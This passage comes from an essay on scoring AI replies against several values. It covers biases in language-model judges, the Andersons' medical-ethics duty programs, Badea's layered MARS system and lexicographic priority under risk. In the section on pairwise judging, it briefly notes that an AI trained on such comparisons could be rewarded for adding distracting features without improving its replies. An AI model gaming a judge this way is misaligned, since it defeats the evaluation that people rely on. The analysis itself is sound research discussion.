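The range of the scale also affects how closely models agree with people. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six language models and 12 graduate students score 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike ordinary correlation, drops when one rater scores consistently higher than another. Models and people agreed most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on the 0 to 10 scale. Both could use fractions on every scale, so the difference didn't come from the number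 of levels available.

They also checked whether each model scored an item equivalently on all three scales. The models mostly did on a set of moral choices, but much less on open-ended judgments of quality, which are probably closer to scoring how a reply treats someone.

The order in which a rubric lists its scores can also affect which one a model chooses. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats a rubric as a multiple-choice question and found that six models favoured options in certain positions. It tested this by moving each score through every position in the list, which suggests averaging over the orders as a remedy. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the order of the rubric and the labels for its levels both shifted scores. It recommends listing the best level first or replacing the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. Letters would also suit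 value profiles because few people would try to add them up.

### Scores that bunch together

Language model judges often use only part of a rating scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reports that several studies have found that they avoid extreme ratings and give scores closer to the middle. Scores can also bunch at the top. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a language model compared AI systems that design lessons and gave all of them nearly full marks on criteria such as inclusivity. The largest gap between systems was under 7% of the scale, while expert teachers saw clearer differences.

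The pattern isn't universal. Sunkavalli found that models scored weak essays relatively generously and strong ones relatively harshly in two of the four English essay sets. The effect was absent in another set and reversed in the last.

Bunched scores produce ties in a value profile, and ties matter most under a lexicographic rule. Suppose freedom ranks first and comfort second, and the model gives every reasonable reply +2 on freedom. Comfort scores will then determine the choice in nearly every case. In the Spinoza-based proposal, the winning replies have nearly constant root scores, which would have the same effect.

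### The halo effect

A *halo effect* occurs when a good impression on one dimension raises the scores on others. A marker who likes an essay's style, for example, may also overrate its argument. Psychologists have documented this in human raters since the 1920s.

A first check is to see how closely the dimensions move together. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, describe a human panel at a global bank that scored ten AI products on nine dimensions, including memory, planning and ease of use. Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when all the dimensions rise and fall together, was 0.98. For k dimensions with an average correlation of c, its standardised form is

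α = kc / (1 + (k − 1)c)

An alpha of 0.98 across nine dimensions implies an average correlation of about 0.84 between them. Ali and colleagues conclude that the panel was mostly scoring how impressive each demonstration was, and that the nine scores contained roughly one and a half dimensions' worth of information.

This is plausible but not conclusive, because a company with good engineers may make a product that really is better at everything. A stricter test is to account for overall quality and see whether the remaining differences correlate. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each sub-score from the essay's quality, the marker's severity and the criterion's difficulty. If markers who are unexpectedly generous to an essay on grammar also tend to be unexpectedly generous to it on argument, the differences between the actual and predicted scores will correlate.

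By this test, the language models showed some halo, but no more than people did when both marked the same essays on the same criteria. On one set of English essays, the median leftover correlation was 0.19 for the models, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human markers. An earlier comparison across different essays had suggested that the models showed more halo than people, and Sunkavalli regards the question as open.

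Scoring each criterion in a separate request cut the median leftover correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheaper models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses separate requests by default for this reason. A more direct test for value profiles would be to change one feature of a reply and see which scores change. If adding a warm opening sentence to the reply about the novel raises its honesty score, one dimension is probably affecting the score on another.

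The halo effect is especially troublesome because it can create false dominance. If one reply's tone leads a model to raise all its scores, that reply may appear to beat its rival on every dimension, and changing the weights or priorities will not reveal the mistake. The halo effect would also make the values in the Spinoza-based proposal seem to rise and fall together, as its author claims they do, whether or not they do.

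### Where model scores work well

The best results come from a project that scored tasks instead of moral qualities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) presents 18 rubrics for what a task demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field or understanding other people's minds. Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, and each level has a description and three example tasks.

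GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, applied the rubrics to 16,108 test questions, producing 289,944 scores. To check them, the researchers compared GPT-4o's scores with the levels that five people had agreed on. The preprint reports an average r_WG, a measure of agreement, of 0.86. This statistic is 1 when ratings are identical and 0 when they vary as much as random ratings would. The result is good, but r_WG stays high when ratings differ slightly. By the usual formula, two ratings one level apart on a six-level scale still get about 0.83.

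The scores also helped predict which new questions a given AI system would get right, a test that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the scores. Predictions based on the scores were better than those based on more opaque features of the text, especially for unfamiliar kinds of task.

A rubric for freedom or relationship would need this kind of validation, with clear levels and examples, independent scorers, and an outcome that the scores should predict. The first two are feasible for moral qualities. The third is harder, because when a reply fails to treat someone as a rational being, there is no result as definite as a wrong answer to a logic question. In the supplement to the published paper, Zhou and colleagues describe their work as purely about capabilities and leave scales for safety to future research.

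### Scoring alone or comparing two

Instead of scoring each reply by itself, a model could compare two replies and pick the better one on a given dimension. Recent studies have produced conflicting results on whether this works better, though it seems easier because the comparison doesn't depend on what +2 means.

*MENLO* (2025) tested how natural AI replies sound in 47 languages. Models that saw two replies side by side did better than models that scored each reply separately, by up to 12.4% on F1 and up to 18% on predicting which reply people preferred. Giving the separate scorers worked examples closed only part of the gap.

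*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that adding distracting features that a language model judge tended to score higher flipped about 35% of its preferences when it compared two replies, but 9% when it scored each reply separately. An AI trained on such comparisons could be rewarded for adding those features without improving its replies.

Forcing a choice can also suggest a difference where there is none. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the average gap between two replies' separate scores was only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini, and neither model significantly favoured one set of replies overall. When the same models had to pick a winner, they often picked a different one when asked again. Allowing ties might help. The comparison procedure in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) allows them and also has the judge report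 its confidence.

These findings are compatible. Seeing two replies together gives the model a point of reference, which helps when the replies differ on the dimension being scored. When they don't, the comparison draws attention to their other differences. For value profiles, this favours comparing replies on dimensions with a clear meaning and scoring them separately on dimensions where a reply could win by sounding good.

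Comparisons also provide less information, because they rank two replies but can't supply the neutral zero that the three-case rule needs. They could support dominance or a lexicographic rule if they form a consistent order, but they may not, since a model can rank A above B, B above C and C above A (*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, 2025). The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of actions. Ten actions on four dimensions require 40 scores but 180 comparisons, or 360 if the model compares each pair in both orders.

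In *MENLO*, the models that saw two replies together still gave each one a score. This may offer a compromise, since it keeps the scale and adds a point of reference. But the frank reply to the novelist might then get +2 on honesty next to the warm reply and only +1 next to a blunter one, so an auditor would need to know which reply it was shown with to interpret the score.

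## Duty scores in medical ethics programs

Between 2004 and 2018 the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson developed several programs that choose between actions by comparing their duty scores, which are signed integers. People supplied most of the scores, and the programs learned how to compare them from cases that ethicists had decided.

Anderson, Anderson and Armen's first program, Jeremy, followed Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. Users estimated how pleasant an action would be for each person affected, from −2 to +2, and how likely that was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplied the two numbers for each person and added up the results. So three people who would very likely be somewhat pleased (2.4 in total) outweigh one person who would very likely suffer badly (−1.6). In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), they abandoned the theory because it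 can permit killing one person to save five.

### Several duties, none always supreme

They turned instead to the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross, who proposed in 1930 that people have several *prima facie* duties, each binding unless a stronger duty overrides it in a given situation. Ross listed seven: keeping promises, making amends for wrongs, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) and improving oneself. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should normally go, but may break the promise to drive an injured stranger to hospital.

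Ross gave no procedure for resolving such conflicts and left them to intuition. The Andersons thought this made it too easy to rationalize, and they write in Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* that people tend to emphasize whichever duty serves their own interests. To remedy this, they borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, who described ethical reasoning as going back and forth between principles and judgments about particular cases, and revising the principles until they fit the judgments. The Andersons gave part of this work to a machine-learning program.

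### A patient who refuses treatment

The resulting program, MedEthEx, advises health workers on one type of dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the health worker can either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal. The program scores each action on three duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy.

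Each score is defined in words. On nonmaleficence, +2 means that the action will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means that it will probably cause severe, preventable harm. The beneficence scores are defined similarly, in terms of the patient's quality of life. On autonomy, trying again always gets −1. Accepting the patient's refusal gets +2 if the health worker believes that it is fully autonomous and +1 otherwise. A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently free from outside pressure and from internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

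Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx on four cases, using verdicts based on the work of two bioethicists and the views of their own project's ethicist. The scores below are in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy:

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Verdict | Preferred action minus the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, for long-held religious reasons | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
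| Medicine that may ease a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | Accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he denies having cancer | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | Try again | (2, 2, −2) |
| Simple surgery to remove a large facial growth, probably because of depression | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | Try again | (0, 4, −2) |

The last column is what the program learns from. MedEthEx also reverses each case to get an example of a wrong preference. It then uses *inductive logic programming*, a technique that searches for logical conditions that all the right examples meet and none of the wrong ones do. From these four cases, it learned that one action is preferable to another if at least one of the following holds:

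- It is at least 3 ahead on autonomy.
- It is no more than 1 behind on nonmaleficence, 3 behind on beneficence and 1 behind on autonomy.
- It is at least 1 ahead on nonmaleficence and no more than 2 behind on autonomy.
- It is at least 3 ahead on beneficence and no more than 2 behind on autonomy.

In the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal scores 3 higher on autonomy than trying again, which is enough by itself, even though the patient will probably die. Trying again meets none of the conditions. With the cancer patient, trying again scores 2 higher on nonmaleficence and only 2 lower on autonomy, so it meets the third condition.

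As Anderson and colleagues put it, the rule is that a health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. They count 18 possible cases of this dilemma (three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy) and report that the rule also covers the 14 they didn't use for training. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the refusal is fully autonomous in half of the 18 cases and the rule never calls for a challenge in those.

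### Neither fixed weights nor a ranking of duties

The antibiotic and cancer cases together rule out a weighted sum of these scores. If n, b and a are the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, accepting the refusal of the antibiotic requires 3a > 4n + 4b, so a must be more than four thirds of n + b. Trying again with the cancer patient requires 2n + 2b > 2a, so a must be less than n + b. No non-negative weights satisfy both conditions.

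A lexicographic rule also fails, because it gives the same answer in both cases and the ethicists wanted different answers. In both cases, trying again is ahead on nonmaleficence and beneficence, while accepting is ahead on autonomy. The health worker would therefore accept both times if autonomy came first, and try again both times if either of the other duties did. Any other rule that considers only which action is ahead on each duty fails for the same reason.

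The failure of fixed weights, which the Andersons cite as a reason for using logical conditions, depends on the integers they chose. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 10 on autonomy instead of 2, the order of the scores would stay the same, and weights of 4 for nonmaleficence, 2 for beneficence and 3 for autonomy would give the right answer in all 18 cases. Accepting would score 18 against 9 for trying again in the antibiotic case, and −3 against 3 in the chemotherapy case. The argument against a lexicographic rule is stronger because it holds under any renumbering that preserves the order.

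The learned conditions still have a practical advantage over this repaired sum, because a nurse can understand "the refusal is fully autonomous" much more easily than a 10 and a set of weights.

### EthEl and GenEth

The Andersons next applied the method to a care robot called EthEl. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, they imagine it working in an assisted-living home, where it can charge its batteries, visit residents, fetch things, remind people about medication or alert a nurse. It scores each action on its duties, updates the scores as circumstances change and uses its learned rule to choose an action.

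In their scenario, a resident in the middle of a conversation puts off taking a medicine that would make him more comfortable. EthEl accepts this and continues its rounds. When he later ignores a second reminder, EthEl tells a nurse, because a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in much pain without the medicine. In a simpler version with two duties, notifying scores (1, −1) on preventing harm and respecting autonomy, while not notifying scores (−1, 1). The difference is (2, −2). The rule for medication reminders favours notifying if it scores at least 1 higher on preventing harm, so EthEl would notify. The Andersons built a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and believed it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

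*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) is a more general tool for deriving such rules and no longer fixes the duties in advance. An ethicist describes a case, says which action is preferable and identifies the ethically relevant features, and the program infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature.

GenEth starts with thresholds so low that every action counts as preferable to every other, then raises them until no wrong preference qualifies. If this also excludes a right preference, it adds an alternative set of thresholds to cover it. The Andersons illustrate this with a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should not take over. This gives a rule that an action is preferable if it scores no more than 1 below the other action on respect for the driver's autonomy. In the second case, the driver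 keeps drifting out of lane for no visible reason, and the car should take over. Taking over scores 2 lower on autonomy, so the first rule excludes it. GenEth therefore adds an alternative condition that an action is also preferable if it scores at least 1 higher on staying in lane.

If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program detects a contradiction. The ethicist then has to reconsider a verdict, add a feature that distinguishes the cases, or widen the scale so that their scores can differ.

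### Five ethicists and 28 questions

To test GenEth, the Andersons wrote 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered them, and 123 of their 140 answers (about 88%) matched the program's. No majority disagreed with the program on any question. Refusal of treatment, the original MedEthEx dilemma, was the most contested topic.

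The result is encouraging but overstates how well the rules extend to new cases, because about 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from. Also, one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with every answer. Together, the other four agreed with 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%, and their individual rates ranged from 75% to 89%. If each question offered the two actions of a GenEth dilemma, random answers would have matched about half the time.

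The test compared only final choices. It didn't check whether the ethicists would have assigned the same scores, or whether a weighted sum would have matched their choices equally well. The Andersons suggest that rewording the questions to emphasize the relevant features more would raise agreement. It probably would, but the test would then show less about whether ethicists notice those features on their own.

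### When subtraction needs equal steps

Subtracting scores, like adding them, assumes that the steps between scores are equal. If MedEthEx renumbered its highest beneficence score from 2 to 4, the gap between that score and 0 would grow from 2 to 4 and meet the fourth condition's threshold of 3. The gap between +1 and −1 would stay at 2, below the threshold.

This problem doesn't affect the 18 cases, because the two actions always have opposite scores on nonmaleficence and on beneficence. If trying again scores +2 on beneficence, accepting scores −2, since the anchor for −2 is that the *other* action would have improved the patient's life significantly. A difference of 4 on beneficence therefore always means a significant improvement, and a difference of 2 a modest one. The differences on autonomy are also unambiguous. But Anderson and colleagues also planned to try the learned rule on other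 dilemmas involving the same duties, where the two actions' scores might not be opposite.

GenEth's check for contradictions is a partial safeguard. If an uneven scale gives the same scores to two cases with opposite verdicts, an ethicist can widen the scale, but only if somebody has entered both cases. It is simpler to use the rule in words, because "fully autonomous", "any violation" and "severe violation" refer to levels on a scale and require no subtraction.

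### Experts' scores and experts' intuitions

The learned rule can be no better than its input scores. In the chemotherapy case, Anderson and colleagues count the months the patient would lose as both a harm and a missed benefit. An assessor who counted them only as a missed benefit would score the two actions (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1). The false rumours case has the same scores, and its verdict is to accept. Whether the doctor should challenge the dying man's denial therefore depends on whether the lost months count as a harm.

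The driving cases also give less weight to hitting a pedestrian than to being hit from behind, and it's hard to see why. When a driver is about to hit a pedestrian, taking control scores +1 on preventing imminent harm and leaving the driver in control scores −1. When the driver brakes for a bale of hay with another car close behind, the scores are +2 and −2. The difference doesn't change either verdict, because a lead of 1 is enough, but it could mislead anyone who reused the scores.

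Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to relying on ethicists' intuitions at all. They argue that irrelevant details can sway moral intuitions, and that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. As they acknowledge, their evidence on the second point is indirect, because the review they cite examines whether ethicists live up to their beliefs. They quote the Andersons' reply that there is "an expertise that comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters". The Andersons also hold that machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may have no neutral option, since doing nothing is also a choice.

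Hooker and Kim's other objection is weaker. They imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison to raise its share price, benefiting 10,000 people. They argue that the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to outweigh the benefits, but only at −2 if there were a single shareholder. This would be a serious problem for a weighted sum. But under a condition like the first one MedEthEx learned, a lead of 3 on autonomy would be enough to favor leaving her alone, however large the benefits of imprisoning her. Their objection is stronger if it is about the source of such a threshold, because the program derives it from the experts' verdicts.

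### Patterns without a precedent

On the MedEthEx scale, two actions can differ by −4 to +4 on each of three duties, which gives 729 combinations. In 151 of them, the learned rule ranks each action above the other. In GenEth, this would mean that the two actions are equally preferable, which is correct when their scores are identical but strange in many other cases. For example, an action that is ahead by 1 on nonmaleficence, 3 on beneficence and 1 on autonomy scores higher on every duty, yet the rule's second condition also makes its rival preferable to it.

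None of these combinations occurs in the 18 medical cases. The driving rule has a similar gap in a situation that could easily arise. Suppose a driver has swerved out of lane to avoid a child, and the car could take control only by steering back. Taking control scores better on staying in lane, while leaving the driver in control scores better on preventing imminent harm. Under the rule, either advantage is enough to make an action preferable, so hitting the child and missing the child rank as equally good.

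The Andersons admit that the driving rule comes from relatively few cases and doesn't cover everything a car might do. They would add the child as a new case and let GenEth revise the rule. This is a fair answer for an adviser that an ethicist keeps correcting, but it is less reassuring for a car that encounters a situation before an ethicist has considered it.

The rule for medication reminders has a further problem when a robot compares many actions. If three actions differ only on autonomy, with scores of −1, 0 and +1, the first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the third beats the first. The Andersons want to use such rules to sort actions into ordered groups of equals, but these three actions can't be sorted that way.

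### Later care robots and advisers

Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, argues that the Andersons' care system shouldn't rely on a rule learned from ethicists, because it treats all residents alike. Some may want a robot to check on them whenever they stop moving for a while, while others would find this intrusive. Misselhorn also considers the system's three duties too few, since they leave out privacy and don't distinguish physical health from mental well-being. She proposes interviewing older people about which values matter to them, then having each robot learn its user's priorities from example scenarios. This was only a plan, but ValuePilot later put a similar idea into practice by having each user rate six values.

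Misselhorn calls the Andersons' approach top-down because its duties come from an ethical theory. But in *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS*, a paper on a system that ranks values in layers, Badea (2022) classes the same programs as bottom-up because they learn from examples. Both descriptions fit MedEthEx, which takes its duties from a textbook and its thresholds from cases.

The Andersons continued with care robots. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes both a simulated and a physical version. The project's website, Machine Ethics, lists later work on how such a robot can explain its choices and on using public opinion in policy decisions. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, by other researchers, also starts from Beauchamp and Childress's medical duties. It replaces thresholds on score differences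 with a *fuzzy cognitive map*, a network of causal links between the details of a patient's case.

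## Values in ranked layers: the MARS system

The Andersons' programs learned from ethicists' verdicts how to compare duties. In Badea's Multi-valued Action Reasoning System, or MARS, the designer decides how values compare in advance, by listing those that bear on a choice and sorting them into ranked layers, or *strata*. Each action gets +1 on a value it promotes, −1 on a value it demotes and 0 on a value it doesn't affect. Promoting a value only means acting in its spirit, so a value can be a duty, a virtue or a consequence.

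MARS adds up an action's scores within each layer but never across layers. It compares two actions by their totals in the top layer and goes down to the next layer only if those totals are equal. If every value has its own layer, the method is the lexicographic rule, and if all the values share one layer, it is an unweighted sum. Arrangements between these two are useful because people may be sure that life matters more than property without wanting to rank one person's life above another's.

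The designer can also change how MARS compares actions within a layer. One version gives the values different weights. Another selects the action with the fewest negative scores and treats negative scores in higher layers as worse. This is similar to how the three-case rule in the Spinoza-based proposal treats root failures.

### Hal and Carla's insulin

Badea's main example comes from Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*. Hal has diabetes and has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. He urgently needs more to survive. Carla also has diabetes, and Hal could take insulin from her house without her knowledge.

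| | Hal's life | Carla's life | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the insulin | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Leave it | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Badea considers a selfish Hal, who ranks his own life above Carla's, and an egalitarian Hal, who puts both lives in the top layer. The table compares them with a plain sum:

| Layers, from the top | Take | Leave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's life / Carla's life / property | 1, −1, −1 | −1, 1, 1 | Take |
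| Both lives / property | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | Leave |
| All three values together | −1 | 1 | Leave |

The selfish Hal's choice depends only on the first layer. For the egalitarian Hal, the two lives cancel out, so his choice depends on Carla's property rights. The plain sum gives the same result because the lives cancel there too.

Three values can be layered in 13 ways, and Hal takes the insulin only in the three that put his own life alone in the top layer. Checking every layering separates results that depend on a disputed ranking from those that don't. Bench-Capon has a similar test for arguments. He links each argument to the value it promotes, and an attack on an argument fails if people rank that argument's value above the attacker's. He calls arguments that survive under every ranking *objectively acceptable*.

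Badea reports that MARS can reproduce the results of several earlier systems, including GenEth, if the designer chooses a suitable way to compare actions. This shows the format is flexible, but it is weak evidence that any particular layering is right, because a designer who already knows the desired answer can often find layers that produce it. For instance, MARS would match all 18 MedEthEx verdicts if the designer put "the refusal is fully autonomous" in the top layer and the three duties, suitably weighted, below it.

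### A life saved and a life endangered

The egalitarian result depends on scoring saving Hal and endangering Carla as equal and opposite, so that the two lives cancel. If the lives matter equally, perhaps Hal shouldn't save his own by taking what belongs to Carla, but the risks to them differ. Hal will die without insulin, whereas Carla may have time to buy more before she runs out. Badea describes her life only as a value that taking the insulin "might" demote.

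MARS allows finer scores, such as any number from −1 to 1. Suppose the danger to Carla is half as serious as certain death, so that taking the insulin scores −0.5 on her life and leaving it scores +0.5. The top-layer totals are now 0.5 for taking it and −0.5 for leaving it, so the egalitarian Hal takes it. He would also take it if Carla's scores were −0.99 and +0.99, because property affects his choice only if the scores for the two lives cancel exactly.

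Each action has one +1 and one −1 in the top layer, so relabelling the scores leaves the totals equal, provided that the same numbers apply to both lives. Distinguishing a death from a danger would break the tie, but a scale with only three levels can't represent that difference.

### Protection from many small gains

Suppose instead that Carla has far more insulin than she needs, so that neither action affects her life. Taking the insulin then scores +1 on Hal's life and −1 on property, while leaving it scores the reverse. Both actions sum to 0 because a plain sum gives Hal's life and Carla's property equal weight. If Carla's privacy is added as a fourth value, since Hal has to enter her house, taking the insulin totals −1 and leaving it totals 1. Hal would then leave the insulin and die if he chose by the plain sum. With the lives in a layer above property and privacy, he takes the insulin,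 and he would still take it if the designer added ten more values to the lower layer that counted against doing so.

This is the main attraction of lexicographic priority. It also makes a value profile harder to manipulate, because nobody can tip the result by splitting a minor value into five overlapping ones. Splitting a value in the top layer could still tip the result, since MARS adds the scores there.

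Philosophers usually call this *lexical priority*, a term that Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025), traces to John Rawls. A common example is the claim that no number of mild headaches could outweigh an innocent person's life. Some people find this obvious and others reject it. Smith also cites the view that convicting one innocent person is wrong no matter how many guilty people the same policy would convict.

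A ranking also makes choices easy to explain. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds someone blocking its way. It can ask the person to move, then wait, or it can sound a loud horn. The robot's first value is never to do anything dangerous, its second is never to annoy anyone, and its goals are to arrive and to arrive without delay. With the goals ranked last, the robot asks. For an urgent delivery, its operators can rank the goals above not annoying people, and it sounds the horn. Near an operating theatre, where the horn is dangerous, it asks even if the delivery is urgent. One value or one group of values accounts for each choice, so the robot could explain it in a sentence.

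Grandi and colleagues' main method has no scores, because a plan either satisfies a value or doesn't. One plan beats another at a given level if it satisfies everything the other does and something more. This would give the egalitarian Hal a different answer from MARS. Taking the insulin protects his life and leaving it protects Carla's, so neither action satisfies everything the other does. The method therefore ranks neither action above the other and never compares them on property. They also offer a version that counts the satisfied values at each level. In that version, each action protects one life, so the comparison moves on to property and Hal leaves the insulin, as in MARS.

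Although Hal still has to do something, the version without counting seems to represent the conflict more accurately, because having one life at stake on each side doesn't make the choice a matter of property.

### Values that matter only in ties

Under a strict ranking, the second value matters only when actions tie on the first. If scores fell at random on a scale with three levels, a third of comparisons would be ties. With seven levels, a seventh would be, and on a scale from 0 to 100, fewer than one in a hundred. The third value matters only when actions tie on both of the first two, which on the 0 to 100 scale would happen about once in 10,000 comparisons. Real scores tend to bunch, which makes ties more common, but a finer scale for the top value still makes the lower values matter less often.

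For example, a council that is choosing a site for an ambulance station might rank response time above cost:

| Site | Average response time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 minutes | £3 million |
| B | 7.4 minutes | £2 million |
| C | 7.8 minutes | £1 million |

If the council measures in tenths of a minute, A wins and the costs don't matter. If it rounds to whole minutes, A and B tie at 7, and B wins because it's cheaper. So the precision of the measurements, which may depend only on the software, determines whether the council spends another million pounds.

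Rounding also treats equal differences unequally. B and C are no further apart than A and B, but only B and C fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. The council could avoid this by treating any difference of less than half a minute as a tie. B would then beat A on cost and C would beat B on cost, but A would beat C on time, so each option would lose to one of the others.

This is a reason to keep the scale for the top value coarse, with each step large enough to justify ignoring all lower-ranked values. The method in Grandi and colleagues has only two levels, satisfied and not satisfied. They acknowledge that it is less suited to values that people satisfy by degree.

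An agent can also set a minimum for each value without ranking anything. In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024) develop such a scheme, in which an outcome is acceptable if it reaches the agent's minimum on every value. A council that wanted an average response within 8 minutes for at most £2 million could accept B or C. It would need another rule to choose between them, and Wyner and colleagues leave that choice for later work.

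### A ranking as a set of steep weights

Lexicographic rules and weighted sums look like opposites, but on a finite scale every lexicographic ranking is also a weighted sum. Suppose an action has four scores from −3 to +3, with the most important first. The following sum ranks any two actions exactly as the lexicographic rule does:

S = 343x₁ + 49x₂ + 7x₃ + x₄

Two actions can differ by at most 6 steps on each score. The lower three scores can change the comparison by at most 6 × (49 + 7 + 1) = 342 points, one less than the 343 points that a single step on the first score is worth. For example, an action that scores (1, −3, −3, −3) gets 343 − 171 = 172, while one that scores (0, 3, 3, 3) gets 171. The first action ranks higher by one point, even though it has the lowest possible scores on the other three values and the second action has the highest. The same pattern holds among the lower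 scores. For example, a step on the second score is worth 49 points, and the last two scores can change the comparison by at most 48.

The weights work like place values in a number. In a decimal number, a nonzero digit in the hundreds place outweighs anything in the tens and units. A seven-level scale needs powers of 7 instead of powers of 10.

Layers also need weights, but these can be less steep. For the egalitarian Hal, weights of 3 on each life and 1 on property are enough because two actions can differ by at most 2 on property. Taking the insulin then scores 3 − 3 − 1 = −1, and leaving it scores 1. The selfish Hal needs weights of 9, 3 and 1, which give 5 for taking it and −5 for leaving it.

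On a finite scale, ranking values differs from weighting them only in degree. Someone who finds strict priority too harsh can, for example, lower the first weight from 343 to 200. A small gain on the top value would then still outweigh most combinations of losses on the other values, but not the most extreme ones.

However, the encoding is fragile. If a designer extends the scale to run from −4 to +4 but keeps the old weights, the lower three scores can contribute up to 8 × 57 = 456 points, which is more than 343. The priority then no longer holds, and no one could tell this from the profiles. The new scale needs weights of 729, 81, 9 and 1. Cubing the scores would also break the encoding, though not the lexicographic rule itself. To give a value strict priority, a program should therefore compare the scores one at a time instead of relying on large weights.

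The weights also protect a value only within a single comparison. If an AI system added up the effects of a policy on many users, 344 people who each gained one step on the lowest value would outweigh one person who lost a step on the highest. A larger weight would only raise the number of people needed. No finite weight can make a life outweigh *any* number of headaches, as long as each headache counts the same.

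### Debreu's result

Steep weights don't work on a continuous scale, even for a single comparison. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no numerical function can represent a lexicographic ranking of two continuous quantities.

To see why, suppose that each action has two scores, x and y, which can be any numbers from 0 to 1, and that x has priority. Suppose also that some function u gives every pair a single number, with higher numbers for better pairs. The argument then has three steps:

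- For each x, the pair (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so there is a gap between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1).
- The gaps for different values of x can't overlap, because every pair with a higher x is better than every pair with a lower one.
- Every gap contains a fraction, so each value of x would have a fraction of its own. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so this is impossible.

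The result rules out a single overall number, but not the ranking. Two pairs can still be compared by x first and then, if those tie, by y. Real scores have limited precision, so in practice some set of steep weights always reproduces the ranking, though the weights soon become enormous. Four scores from 0 to 100 in steps of 0.01 need a top weight about a trillion times the bottom one.

### Small chances of a grave wrong

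So far each action has had known scores, but many real actions only risk a grave wrong. The standard way to compare risky actions is by *expected utility*, which multiplies the value u of each possible outcome O by its probability, given the action A, and adds up the results:

EU(A) = Σ Pr(O | A) × u(O)

Smith explains two problems that this causes for absolute priority. The most direct way to make a death worse than any number of headaches is to give it a value of minus infinity. Suppose a patient will die without treatment, and a doctor can choose between three medicines that all cure the disease. The first has a 20% chance of causing a fatal reaction, the second a 1% chance, and the third a chance of far less than one in a million. Minus infinity times any positive probability is still minus infinity, so all three medicines come out equally bad and the doctor may give any of them, which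 is the problem of *permissiveness*.

Scoring deaths and headaches separately solves this problem. If a death counts as (−1, 0) and a headache as (0, −1), the doctor can calculate the expected value of each number. The first medicine gets (−0.2, 0), the second gets (−0.01, 0) and the third gets the highest score on deaths, so the doctor should choose the third. A value profile with ranked dimensions has the same structure, which is a reason to prefer profiles to a single number.

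The second problem remains. Suppose a friend has a headache and you could drive to a pharmacy for painkillers, with a one in 10 million chance of killing someone on the way. Any positive chance of a death makes the first number negative, so you should stay at home, however many headaches the drive would relieve. Few people live this way, and a moral theory that required it would forbid most ordinary activities.

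Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, disputes critics' conclusion that risk makes absolute priorities unworkable, arguing that some overlooked tools from decision theory let such priorities give satisfactory guidance. Smith describes these tools as the separate scores and a threshold below which people may ignore a risk. The threshold can vary with what is at stake and how much time there is to decide. With a threshold of one in 5 million, the drive counts as (0, 0), which is better than leaving the friend with a headache, at (0, −1). A certain death is still worse than any number of headaches.

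### Small risks that add up

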